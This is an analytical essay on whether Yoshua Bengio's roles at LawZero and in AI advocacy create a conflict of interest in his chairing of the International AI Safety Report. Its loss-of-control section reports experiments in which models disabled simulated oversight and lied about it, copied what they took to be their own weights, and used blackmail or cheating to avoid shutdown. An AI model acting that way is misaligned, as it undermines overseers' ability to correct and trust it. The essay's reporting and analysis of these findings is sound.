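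Bengio told Goldman that LawZero would face difficult decisions that were not only technical, such as whom to work with and how to share its research. He wanted the board to help keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". Having someone else chair the board is a real check on a founder. But not all board members are outsiders to his campaigns, as Harari co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper that called for AI regulation.

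Neither the launch announcement nor Goldman's article on the board mentions a conflict-of-interest policy. LawZero may well have one, since nonprofits often keep such policies internal. To be useful here, it would have to cover Bengio's work as Chair, for example by stating whether he should let others decide how the Report describes the methods LawZero is developing or competing methods.

LawZero's announcements and its biography of Bengio list his titles but do not mention whether he takes a salary. He cannot own shares in LawZero in the usual sense, because it is a nonprofit. The same pages do not mention patents on Scientist AI, who would own them, or who would receive any income from the products planned for 2027. Nothing in them suggests that he is making money from LawZero, and he may be unpaid. LawZero could clarify this by publishing his salary, if he has one, and any patents in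 his name.

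## How far the report's text differs from his own views

LawZero gave Bengio a stake in how governments see the danger from AI agents, and the rules had already given him the final say on the Report's wording. If either influenced the text in favour of his opinions, comparing the Report with what he has written under his own name should show signs of it. The published editions, which ministers read, don't record who asked for which wording, so a cautious sentence may come from Bengio himself or from a panel member who insisted on it.

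### When human-level AI may arrive

In 2023 Bengio gave the Senate a range for when human-level AI might arrive, from a few years to a few decades at most. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives no such range in its summary. It mentions artificial general intelligence mainly to explain that the term has no agreed definition and is not the report's subject. It describes possible progress in the coming months and years as "anything from slow to extremely rapid", which is as consistent with a sceptic's expectations as with Bengio's dates.

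The second edition is more specific. Bengio and his colleagues present four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. In the fastest, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work like remote employees, though robots still lag behind. This is roughly the milestone Bengio described to the senators, and 2030 is towards the short end of his range. But they call all four scenarios plausible, give no probabilities, and illustrate the slow ones as carefully as the fast ones. For example, passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. A minister would learn that nobody can rule out human-level AI by 2030, which was also Bengio's argument in 2023 for preparing early, but not how likely he thinks it is.

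When the report's writers give probabilities, they take them from forecasters. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two. Skilled general forecasters put it at 8 per cent. In September 2026, Bengio and his co-authors warned of a more extreme version of the same event, saying that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less.

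On at least one measure, models have since improved faster than the experts in the 2026 edition expected. The experts gave even odds that models would solve 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that models had reached 94 per cent on the benchmark by September 2026. A reader who relied on the Report's forecasts would have prepared too slowly for this progress. Bengio had made no forecast for this test, however, and mathematics is only part of what he means by human level.

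### How likely loss of control is

In December 2023 Bengio wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". Thirteen months later, the 2025 edition described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios" and reported a broad consensus that existing AI lacked the abilities to bring one about. It said that some experts thought such a scenario implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The passage does not indicate Bengio's own view, which the rules require him to leave out as Chair.

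By 2026 the report's wording had moved closer to his own views. Bengio and colleagues now call the scenarios "hypothesised" and write that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction. They describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Eight months earlier, on a slide for the California Assembly, Bengio had called it extremely severe and of "unknown likelihood".

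The Chair's slide was milder than his Senate statement, in which he had denied that the possibility was remote. The slide may reflect his eighteen months of work with people who disagreed with him, rather than being the source of the Report's finding.

The report's analysis also resembles Bengio's. According to the 2026 edition, loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Bengio and his co-authors had written in the Scientist AI paper that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. The two lists match closely, but both also resemble the means, motive and opportunity of criminal investigations, so other researchers could easily have arrived at the same list.

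The tone changed mostly because the writers had more experiments to report. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models had become better at telling a test from real use. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

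The International AI Safety Report describes the setting each time. It adds that models that behave like this usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that existing systems could not carry out the long plans a real loss of control would need. In his endorsement of SB 53, Bengio had described similar findings more starkly, saying that advanced systems had used blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. The 2026 edition also includes a case of blackmail, in which an early chatbot threatened a user, but calls it unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

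The Report is narrower than Bengio's own account in one respect. In 2023 he warned the Senate that people might lose control gradually, as competition pushed them to hand more decisions to machines. The 2026 Report calls this "passive" loss of control and leaves it out of its main discussion, though it covers some similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy.

The International AI Safety Report is less careful in one sentence near the end, which says that policymakers working on loss of control "must prepare" for it, though this may only describe those officials' job. A few lines later, the report includes the counterargument that keeping AI out of critical systems could mean losing its benefits there.

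### What governments should do

Bengio and the Report differ most on policy. He wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before training and again before deployment. He also wants licences, compulsory insurance and a ban on superintelligence. In the introduction to the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors left it to policymakers to choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" for risks that remain ambiguous. Bengio had already told the Senate in 2023 that he leaned towards prudence.

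The interim edition was closer to Bengio's views in appealing to the precautionary principle, the idea that serious possible harm justifies action before the evidence is complete. How much caution to exercise is a policy question that science alone cannot answer, though the passage can be defended as a call for research. The Report moved away from Bengio on this point between May 2024 and January 2025, while he kept using the principle under his own name, for example at the California hearing.

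The Report includes his central demand as one option among others. The 2025 Report mentions risk frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, which it says "may reduce" the evidence dilemma. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and his team discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would probably have to produce documents of this kind under his proposals. The team report that few developers have adopted safety cases so far and that their suitability for general-purpose AI "remains contested".

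The report's treatment of red lines is better evidence that its text is independent of Bengio's own views. He backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Less than five months later, the International AI Safety Report listed red lines in a table of ways to reduce risk, but it also included the main objections to them, noting that the literature finds them hard to agree on and hard to enforce.

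Readers who already favour regulation will still find plenty to support their view. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study which found that companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. It also says that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, and that some researchers think developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk management. Bengio's case for binding rules depends on claims like these. The claims come from the research literature, and the evidence dilemma includes a warning against acting too early. Even so, a minister who accepted all these claims would already accept much of Bengio's case.

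The editions contain very little about the state legislation he campaigned for. Neither the executive summary nor the introduction of the 2025 edition, published four months after the veto of SB 1047, mentions the bill. The 2026 edition's survey of new AI laws omits it and describes SB 53 in half a sentence, as a law that sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. The 2026 edition groups SB 53 with laws from the EU and South Korea and states that it is too early to assess the effects of any of them in detail.

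The November 2025 update came out two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's California bill, but the law appears only in the list of references. The text uses that entry's number to cite China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is almost certainly an editing slip. The update therefore did little to promote a law that Bengio supported.

### Whether developers should release model weights

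Anyone who has a model's weights can run and change it. In December 2023, Bengio wanted a regulator to decide whether a company could publish the weights of a powerful model. During the SB 1047 campaign, he stressed that nobody can recall a model after its release. The 2025 International AI Safety Report makes the same point, but it also says open weights help research, innovation and transparency.

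The contributors reported a "high-level consensus" that the right test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. This test favors open release more than Bengio's proposal does, because a new open model may add little danger if a similar one is already available. The 2026 Report kept the test but moved closer to his position by warning that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

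New evidence moved the report in the same direction. In August 2024, Bengio pointed to an open model people were using to generate child pornography. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and his team reported that modified open image generators had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child abuse material. They also found that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability in a closed model might soon be available to everyone.

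The Report treats the case for open models more fairly than Bengio did in his dispute with Fei-Fei Li. She had argued that university researchers depend on open models, and his reply concentrated on the dangers. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss her argument at some length. They write that open weights let poorly funded groups study models they could never afford to train and adapt them, including for minority languages. They add that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

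In the same section, the International AI Safety Report states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating ...". This recommendation is hard to reconcile with policy neutrality, although it is addressed to companies and few people would argue for the opposite. It asks for less than Bengio does, since it leaves the release decision with the developer.

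### His own research in the Report

In the chapter on risks in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give two sentences to an approach that closely matches Bengio's own method, Scientist AI, without naming it or LawZero. They mention research that tries to "disentangle agency from predictive abilities" and so create non-agentic systems that are "trustworthy by design", and they suggest that such systems could add a layer of oversight alongside "less reliable guardrails". Bengio had used almost the same phrase as "trustworthy by design" in the title of a talk on his method.

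The report gives non-agentic AI only two sentences in 220 pages, which does little to promote it. The next chapter has a table of 17 kinds of technical safeguard, including data filtering, sandboxes and watermarks, each with its weaknesses, and non-agentic AI is not among them. The wording of the two sentences is generous, though. "Less reliable" implies that non-agentic AI would be more reliable than other guardrails, which nobody has yet shown, and the report mentions no drawback. Two paragraphs later it calls AI control, the study of how to manage systems that may be misaligned, "nascent", a word that also fits non-agentic AI.

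The International AI Safety Report is stricter about mathematical proofs that a model meets safety conditions. According to the Report, researchers cannot yet apply such proofs to large models and have not tested them against many kinds of attacker. Five months later, LawZero published its own mathematical argument for Scientist AI. That argument is a different kind of proof, but the Report gives readers reason to ask whether it holds for a real system.

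Bengio is an author of at least eight of the 175 works cited in the November 2025 update. The reference list shortens long author lists, so there may be more. Two of the eight are the Report's own publications, and the other six make up about one reference in thirty. This is not a suspicious number for a scientist as widely cited as Bengio. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the writers, appears on at least twelve.

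The use of one of these papers is more questionable. The writers do not cite the 2025 paper on Scientist AI, but they cite its forerunner, "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?", as one of three sources for their statement that monitoring and intervention "can prevent many potential harms". That paper is a largely theoretical account of how a guardrail might estimate a limit on the risk of harm, so it is weak evidence that monitoring prevents harm in practice. Another of the three sources reports a test of filters over thousands of hours of attempted attacks, so the statement would still have support without Bengio's paper.

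He also co-wrote "Generative AI Models Should Include Detection Mechanisms as a Condition for Public Release", a paper whose title is a policy demand. The report cites it only to support the statement that researchers are developing such detectors, which is how a neutral review should use an advocate's work.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on research priorities for AI safety, at least six times. Bengio is the document's first author. The Report describes it as the work of "AI scientists from multiple countries" and does not mention in that passage that its Chair was one of them. Several other contributors to the Report also signed the document, and a review of the field could hardly ignore it. But one citation is for the "deep historical roots" of worries about loss of control, which is an odd use of a document from 2025.

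### Keeping the two voices apart

The editions separate Bengio's own words from the team's with a foreword he signs in each, personal notes he has added to some, and a disclaimer that covers the rest.

| Edition | Institutions beside his name | Disclaimer on the Chair's views | Personal note |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, interim | Université de Montréal, Mila | "does not represent" | At the end |
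| January 2025 | Université de Montréal, Mila | "does not represent" | At the front, on OpenAI's o3 |
| November 2025, update | Université de Montréal, LawZero, Mila | "does not necessarily represent" | None |
| February 2026 | Université de Montréal, LawZero, Mila | "does not necessarily represent" | None |

The forewords are mostly thanks and explanation. In his foreword to the UK government's interim edition, Bengio promised to address experts' disagreements "with intellectual honesty". LawZero appeared beside his name in the foreword to the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, four months after LawZero's launch. The signature did not show that LawZero was developing a remedy for some of the risks under review.

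The note on o3 is the most personal text in any of the full editions. After the writers stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released early test results for o3, a new model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added two pages in his own name. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He saw the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, with possibly "profound implications" for AI risks.

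He also wrote that nobody outside OpenAI had information about how o3 performed in real use, and that the results neither confirmed nor ruled out major new risks. A year later, the second International AI Safety Report largely supported his assessment. It reported that giving models more computing power to work on each problem, the technique he had singled out, had become widespread and brought large gains.

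A signed note is a good way for a chair to add late news without attributing it to the other contributors. But footnotes at five points in the key findings and the executive summary refer readers to the Chair's note, including where the contributors describe experts' disagreement over the pace of progress. Anyone who followed them would read the Chair's view of the newest evidence alongside the team's more cautious account. The footnotes were probably less of a problem than leaving out o3, which would have made the edition look dated on the day it appeared.

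The change in the disclaimer is less important than it looks. Taken literally, the old wording denied that the Report represented the views of Bengio or any other individual contributor, which cannot have been true of every page. The new wording, "does not necessarily represent", is more accurate and still covers the writers, advisers and governments as well as the Chair. The change came between January and November 2025. Bengio also launched LawZero in that period, but nothing links the two events. Both versions state that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, so he is responsible even for any statements he disagrees with.

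The contributors have also changed how they describe their own disagreements. In 2025 they admitted that they disagreed on several questions, as they already had in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The conclusion of the 2026 edition still lists differences over how fast AI will improve and how severe the risks may become, but it reports "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. One of these is that current methods of managing risk are "improving but insufficient", which Bengio has been saying for years. The report does not specify the standard that these methods fail to meet.

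### Where listeners may confuse the roles

These separations are easier to maintain in writing than in an interview. At the February 2026 launch, Bengio told Transformer when he stopped speaking as Chair, but he had already said that it was up to policymakers to act. That remark went a little beyond the Report, which calls itself "not prescriptive about what should be done". Policymakers can respond to evidence by deciding to wait, and the evidence dilemma exists because waiting is sometimes right.

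In September 2026 an AFP headline quoted Bengio as saying "We're losing control". The International AI Safety Report, which he had signed off seven months earlier, defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control and stated that current systems could not cause it. He had new evidence by September, because AI agents had since broken into other companies' systems, and he may have meant the phrase more loosely. News outlets also write their own headlines and tend to keep the strongest phrase. But someone who knew him as the Report's Chair could easily have taken the headline for an update to its findings.

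His UN post adds to the confusion. When he called for licensing at the Security Council, at least one account described him as co-chair of the UN panel, though he had not used the title. Because he holds two neutral posts, he would have to say he was speaking for neither to be sure that nobody mistook his opinion for a finding.

### The narrower scope of 2026

The choice of subjects brought the Report closer to Bengio's concerns than any change of wording did. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2026 edition that limiting it to "emerging risks" left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

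The tables of contents show that the 2026 edition dropped more than the four subjects in the footnote. The 2025 edition had separate sections on 13 kinds of risk, and the 2026 edition has eight. The sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration are also gone, and a section on human autonomy is new. The section on loss of control shrank from ten pages to eight, but its share of the chapter on risks rose from about 11 to 15 per cent because the rest of the chapter shrank more. The 2025 share excludes the section on open weights, which moved to another chapter.

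Bengio gives a further reason in his foreword, besides wide consultation and the wish to complement other assessments. He writes that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The writers argue similarly in the introduction that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited. They also appeal to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley in 2023, which emphasised the particular safety risks at the frontier of AI.

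These are reasonable grounds for an assessment that must cover a fast-moving field every year, and the earlier sections on privacy and copyright had not become wrong. The appeal to Bletchley is the weakest because, as the writers note, the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. It would therefore have supported the old scope equally well.

Bengio's own worries do not easily explain the loss of the section on market concentration, since he and his co-authors listed weakened checks on power among the main risks of automated AI research in the September 2026 paper. The narrower edition also still covers problems short of catastrophe, including scams, unreliable answers and effects on jobs. But a critic who thinks that bias and surveillance deserve as much attention as rogue AI would see the cut as taking a side, however balanced the wording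 of the remaining sections.

It would help if another body had clearly taken over the missing subjects. The writers name the UN panel, which was the obvious candidate. But Bengio now co-chairs it, and Tucker and colleagues complained that its preliminary report had the same tilt towards frontier AI.

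## Whether he had a conflict of interest

Choosing subjects close to his own concerns does not by itself give a chair a conflict of interest. Under the IPCC's standard, a person has a conflict if an interest could significantly impair their objectivity, whether or not it did. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, has a conflict when that company comes before her, even if she rules fairly. So the balanced and slanted passages in the Report cannot prove whether Bengio had a conflict.

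His belief that advanced AI may be catastrophic is a prior opinion, which the IPCC calls bias. His post at LawZero is an interest. His campaigns are harder to classify, because signing a letter gives him no job or income to protect. But a scientist who has asked the US Senate and the UN Security Council for strict controls has tied his reputation to the danger being real, and he would find it awkward to publish a report concluding that the danger was small. If that counted as an interest too, almost every prominent AI researcher would have a conflict, including those who have publicly dismissed the danger, and the term would not help in choosing a chair.

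### Who has accused him of what

There is no known formal complaint about Bengio's chairmanship. The most detailed public criticism of his overlapping roles came in November 2026 from Peter Kahl, who writes the newsletter Governing Silence. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) notes that, besides chairing the Report and co-chairing the UN panel, Bengio advises a British research fund, sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl says he is raising "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist". He accepts that each appointment makes sense but objects that each institution checks only its own decision, so possibly nobody has examined how the posts affect one another.

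Others have criticized the UN panel. Someone influenced by the donor ties that Ahmed reported would probably go easy on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Bengio has not.

In October, three of the Umeå researchers who had questioned the panel's independence in July criticised its first thematic brief, which is about the break-in at Hugging Face. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery that needs a computational fix, and neglected corporate liability. LawZero is trying to build a computational fix, so the criticism bears on Bengio's interests. But he has also demanded that AI companies carry liability insurance, which is close to what these critics want.

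The UK pays for the Report, while Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute fund LawZero. Fortune (2026) described these two donors as "existential-risk funders". A hostile reader could overlook the separate funding and make the further charge that people who fear extinction from AI are paying the scientist who assesses that risk for governments.

The case against Bengio is therefore mostly implicit. Testing it fairly requires assembling the strongest version of arguments that his critics have made only in part, or about other bodies.

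### The American decision

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and some people may take this as a judgement on its chair. Bengio confirmed the decision when the edition came out and said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's request for comment. One of its officials, Saif Khan, had sat on the panel for the UK government's interim edition.

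It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were simply withdrawing from international agreements. In January 2026 the US had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Neither explanation involves Bengio's campaigns or LawZero, so the decision should not count as evidence against him.

The decision was largely symbolic, since the Report does not depend on American support. It still matters for the Report's purpose, because most leading AI developers are American and are subject first to American law.

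### Can a campaigner chair a neutral review?

The simplest argument against Bengio is that someone who campaigns for AI laws cannot lead a neutral assessment of AI. He plainly does campaign, and campaigners plausibly interpret evidence in favour of their cause. In his October 2026 essay, Bengio admitted to past motivated reasoning, which had kept him from worrying about AI. It could presumably also lead him to worry too much. The rules give him the final say, so his leanings could influence the report's text.

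The argument also assumes that nobody else corrects those leanings, which is its weakest step. Bengio's team included people who disagreed with him. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to the interim and 2026 editions, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition. The two argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly, and they are among the best-known sceptics of predictions about superintelligence. Members of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also contributed to the 2025 edition, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI's economic gains to be modest, was also a senior adviser in 2026.

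Narayanan and Kapoor were more than token critics, because they have a large audience and could have embarrassed Bengio by resigning or by criticising the text in public. But senior advisers do not control the wording, and Kapoor was one of 33 writers. Four of the others came from Apollo Research, SaferAI and Forethought, which concentrate on severe or long-term risks from advanced AI. Many of the rest work at universities, and we can infer little about their beliefs from their employers. The contributor list that Bengio and colleagues published shows that he let serious critics in, but there is no record of how often they won an argument.

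It is also hard to say who would have been a better chair. A scientist who knows the field well enough to lead such a review will have views on whether AI is dangerous. If the UK had chosen Yann LeCun, who has dismissed the fear of extinction, Bengio's supporters could have made the same complaint about him. They would have had a stronger case, because LeCun worked for Meta at the time.

Campaigning by itself gave Bengio a bias that the team had to balance, and the list of contributors suggests that it made a real attempt to do so. The attempt would be more convincing if someone other than Bengio had final approval of the passages closest to his campaigns.

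### Whether he borrowed the Report's authority

Bengio might also have misused the post by lending its authority to his own demands. That would be true only if the chairmanship added to the authority he already had, his listeners connected it with his advocacy, and he encouraged the connection or did too little to prevent it.

Bengio was famous before 2023, and the UK presumably chose him partly because his reputation would help the Report. But the chairmanship suggests that some 30 governments trust his reading of the evidence, which no scientific prize can do. Kahl raises a related possibility, which he calls speculative, that earlier appointments helped Bengio get later ones. The sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern, in which recognition attracts more recognition, the Matthew effect. When the UK appointed Bengio, it mentioned his membership of a UN advisory board as one of his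 credentials. An outsider cannot tell whether later institutions judged him independently or relied on earlier appointments.

Listeners connect his roles. The photograph above the October article by Tucker and colleagues shows him at the Security Council in September, and the caption identifies him as the UN panel's co-chair.

The UK made some confusion about his role unavoidable when it wrote his job description. *International Resource* (2025), an April procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says that the Chair would "lead in promoting the report directly with policymakers", at conferences and in the media. As Chair, Bengio therefore has a duty to talk about AI risk to the same ministers and journalists he lobbies as a private citizen. He can only tell them which role he is speaking in, as he did with Transformer when he gave his view on an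 international agreement.

His record on the third point is good, with exceptions such as his slides for the California Assembly, where one sentence would have separated his title from his proposals. This is a complaint about how he used his position, and it would be a conflict of interest only if he or an institution of his stood to gain. It is hard to see what either would have gained before June 2025.

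### The same people in both roles

Some of the people who helped Bengio with his advocacy also helped produce the Report. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Bengio thanked thirteen people for feedback. Four of them held formal posts on the Report at some stage, and a fifth commented on a draft.

| Thanked in December 2023 | Interim edition, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
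| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer | Special adviser to the Chair in the planning phase, then a consultant |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific coordinator | Scientific adviser to the Chair in the planning phase, then a consultant |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Secretariat, at Mila | Secretariat, at Mila |
| Marc-Antoine Guérard | Not named | Secretariat, at Mila |
| Alan Chan | Not named | Informal reviewer |

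Stuart Russell advised on both editions of the report and Geoffrey Hinton on the second, and both signed the SB 1047 letter with Bengio. Dawn Song, a senior adviser to the interim edition, and Zeng Yi, China's nominee to its panel, later signed the Venice statement with him. The 2026 edition names Tino Cuéllar as an informal reviewer. He is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who joined LawZero's board weeks before the edition came out.

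How much this matters depends on what the shared work involved. Someone can give feedback on a statement without agreeing with it, and a good critic is worth thanking for his objections. Prud'homme, Guérard and Mindermann all worked at Mila, which Bengio then directed. A professor who has to start an international report within weeks will naturally turn to people he knows. The field was also small in 2023, so any team that covered loss of control would have included some of Bengio's collaborators.

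The overlap is greatest among the people closest to the Chair. No one on the writing team for the second edition, published in 2026, is on the list of people Bengio thanked in 2023, including the lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. But Privitera and Mindermann advised him from February to July 2025, while the team was planning that edition, which is normally when people settle the scope. The foreword attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation, and there is no evidence that either adviser pushed for it. Still, both had worked with Bengio on the risks that worried him, so they were probably less likely than others to warn him that "emerging risks" resembled his own list.

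In the April 2025 notice, DSIT officials wrote that it was "essential" for the writing group to be accountable to the Chair, and that hiring people through Mila, "Yoshua's organisation", would create a direct link. This arrangement protects the writers from civil servants who might want a paragraph softened, but it doesn't protect a writer who disagrees with Bengio. It may even make disagreement more awkward, since the institute he founded handles the contract. Many of the writers had jobs elsewhere, which should have made it easier for them to disagree with him.

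All of this makes groupthink more likely, but it is a conflict of interest only for people who stood to gain from the Report's findings. To judge whether Bengio did, one has to look at LawZero and Mila.

### What LawZero stood to gain

The case that LawZero gave Bengio a conflict of interest is the most serious of the four. He leads LawZero, whose income depends on funders believing that AI is dangerous and that existing safeguards are inadequate. Its largest prospective funders are now governments, and he has the final say over a Report meant to shape what governments believe. He therefore has a second interest that could influence how he carries out his duty as chair.

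Most of this is fact, but LawZero would gain most from a report that found the danger serious, present remedies weak and a different kind of AI promising, rather than from the gloomiest report possible. A minister who concluded that no safeguard could ever work might try to stop advanced AI altogether and would have little reason to pay for a new design. The 2026 edition comes fairly close to the report that would help LawZero most, since it judges current methods insufficient and includes two favorable sentences about non-agentic systems.

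His best reply is that his opinions led to LawZero, since he warned of catastrophe and asked for safety research in 2023, two years before he had an organisation to fund. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that he exaggerates for money, but a weaker one to the charge of conflict, because an interest acquired later can still make an old opinion harder to give up. If new experiments showed ordinary AI agents to be safe, he would have to explain to LawZero's staff and to two governments why they should carry on, a difficulty he would not have faced in 2023.

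One can also reply that the Report has only a small influence on LawZero's funding. Canada had its own reasons to invest, including its wish for a domestic AI industry, and the escaped agents of summer 2026 probably frightened more ministers than the 220-page Report did. This makes the conflict smaller but does not remove it, because wanting an organisation to survive impairs its leader's judgement about as often as money does.

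By the IPCC's standard, Bengio has had a conflict of interest since June 2025. The conflict applies to the two Key Updates and the second edition, but not to the interim report or the first full one. It also doesn't extend to every subject, since LawZero has nothing obvious to gain from what the Report finds about scams or jobs. The sections on loss of control and technical safeguards do directly concern LawZero's work.

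Canada and Germany made their large funding commitment seven months after the second edition, so it cannot have influenced that text. Canada's earlier letter of intent shows only that talks were already under way. The commitment may also have come after Bengio's term as Chair ended. Kahl dates the end of Bengio's last documented term to 31 March 2026 and found no renewal, although Bengio's website still listed him as Chair in November.

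### Money from the Report's sponsor

LawZero also has a less well-known grant from the British government. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which houses the Report's Secretariat, launched a research fund called the Alignment Project. The UK government offered researchers up to £1 million each and named Bengio first among the members of an expert advisory board that would guide the project. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropy and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero.

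| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August 2024 | The UK signs a £200,000 contract with Mila for work on the Report, without competition |
| 23 April 2025 | DSIT announces a £720,000 contract with Mila for the second edition, also without competition |
| 3 June 2025 | Estimated start of that contract; LawZero announces its launch on the same day |
| July 2025 | Bengio joins the Alignment Project's advisory board |
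| February 2026 | Second edition appears; the Alignment Project has 60 funded projects, including LawZero's |
| 31 March 2026 | Estimated end of the Mila contract |

In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about the grant. According to Kahl, the government answered that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads. That is about £33,000 a month, enough for a few researchers. The total is well under 1 per cent of what Canada and Germany have promised. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The government added that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

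If that is right, Bengio did not vote for his own grant. An adviser can still help decide which kinds of research a fund should look for, and Kahl points out that the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board. Bengio could have influenced the call only if officials had consulted him beforehand, and they have not said whether they did. The question in the Lords also covered what interests the advisers had declared and whether any had stepped aside, but the published answer did not address either point.

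This grant gives Bengio a reason to stay on good terms with the AI Security Institute, which publishes research on AI risks and so contributes to the evidence his team assesses. It gives him no particular reason to exaggerate the danger, which is the problem critics usually imagine. The Report looks a little less independent of the UK when the institute that supports its staff is also paying some of LawZero's.

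The Mila contracts are easier to defend. They total £920,000, and the second pays for the writers, designers and editors who produce the Report. The UK government gave technical reasons in its 2024 notice for not inviting other bids. Mila earns the same amount whatever the Report concludes, although it could lose the next contract if the chair fell out with the sponsor.

DSIT considered conflicts of interest before the second award. Public procurement law requires a conflicts assessment, and officials answered "Yes" on the form to the question of whether they had prepared or revised one. They have not published it, and a minister told the Lords that the law requires only confirmation that it exists. Officials recorded the assessment on 23 April 2025, six weeks before LawZero's launch. *International Resource*, the later award notice on the UK's procurement website, Find a Tender, dates the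 decision to 19 May. Officials may well have known by then what Bengio was planning, since LawZero was developed inside Mila. Nobody outside the department can check whether they took his plans into account.

### How the UK handled another chair

The British government has been more open about a similar problem at ARIA, its agency for high-risk research. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, intended to take a job at Anthropic. The science minister, Chris McDonald, told a House of Commons committee by letter that officials then assessed both actual and perceived conflicts under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would not profit from what he learned at ARIA.

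This was not enough to keep him in his position. The news that Anthropic had hired Clifford became public on 2 September, and he resigned four days later, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Even for the two-month handover, officials barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required fortnightly reports on how the safeguards were working.

Clifford's conflict was more serious than Bengio's, because he was joining a company with billions at stake while chairing a body that hands out public money, whereas Bengio runs a nonprofit and chairs a review. It is also unclear whether the same code applies to Bengio, since DSIT describes him as a direct ministerial appointment and the Report has no board. But the same remedy would have been easy to apply. Bengio could have let the lead writers settle the wording on non-agentic AI and rival safeguards, with a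 line in the Report explaining the arrangement. He may have done something like this in private, but the contributors' pages do not mention it.

### What readers could find out

The Report has listed LawZero beside Bengio's name since the autumn of 2025, so he did not hide the connection from readers. The UN's *Panel Members* page also gives his title there, co-president. The UK government described LawZero elsewhere as his organisation, but when it announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the Alignment Project's coalition, it listed him among the advisers with only his Montréal and Mila titles.

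An affiliation shows where someone works, but not who funds the employer, what shares the person owns or what they would gain from a particular finding. Two of the 2026 writers, including the lead writer Stephen Clare, are listed only as "Independent", which is no doubt accurate but doesn't help readers judge whether they have a conflict of interest.

Other scientific bodies ask for more disclosure. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues compared the IPCC's confidential forms with two systems that are more open. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. Tucker and colleagues also argued that disclosure is not enough without rules on when a member must step aside.

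The UN panel falls somewhere in between. Its founding resolution did not specify how the panel should settle its working methods, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to governments' failure to agree. According to Kahl, the UN nevertheless assessed declarations of interests before nominating the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. If so, Bengio has presumably declared LawZero to the UN in some detail. The Report could have required him to submit the same form.

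### Companies and nonprofits

From the start, the team was strict about one kind of interest and kept company representatives out of the interim edition. The contributors' list also includes a note that Pascale Fung had advised on the edition before she took a job at Meta.

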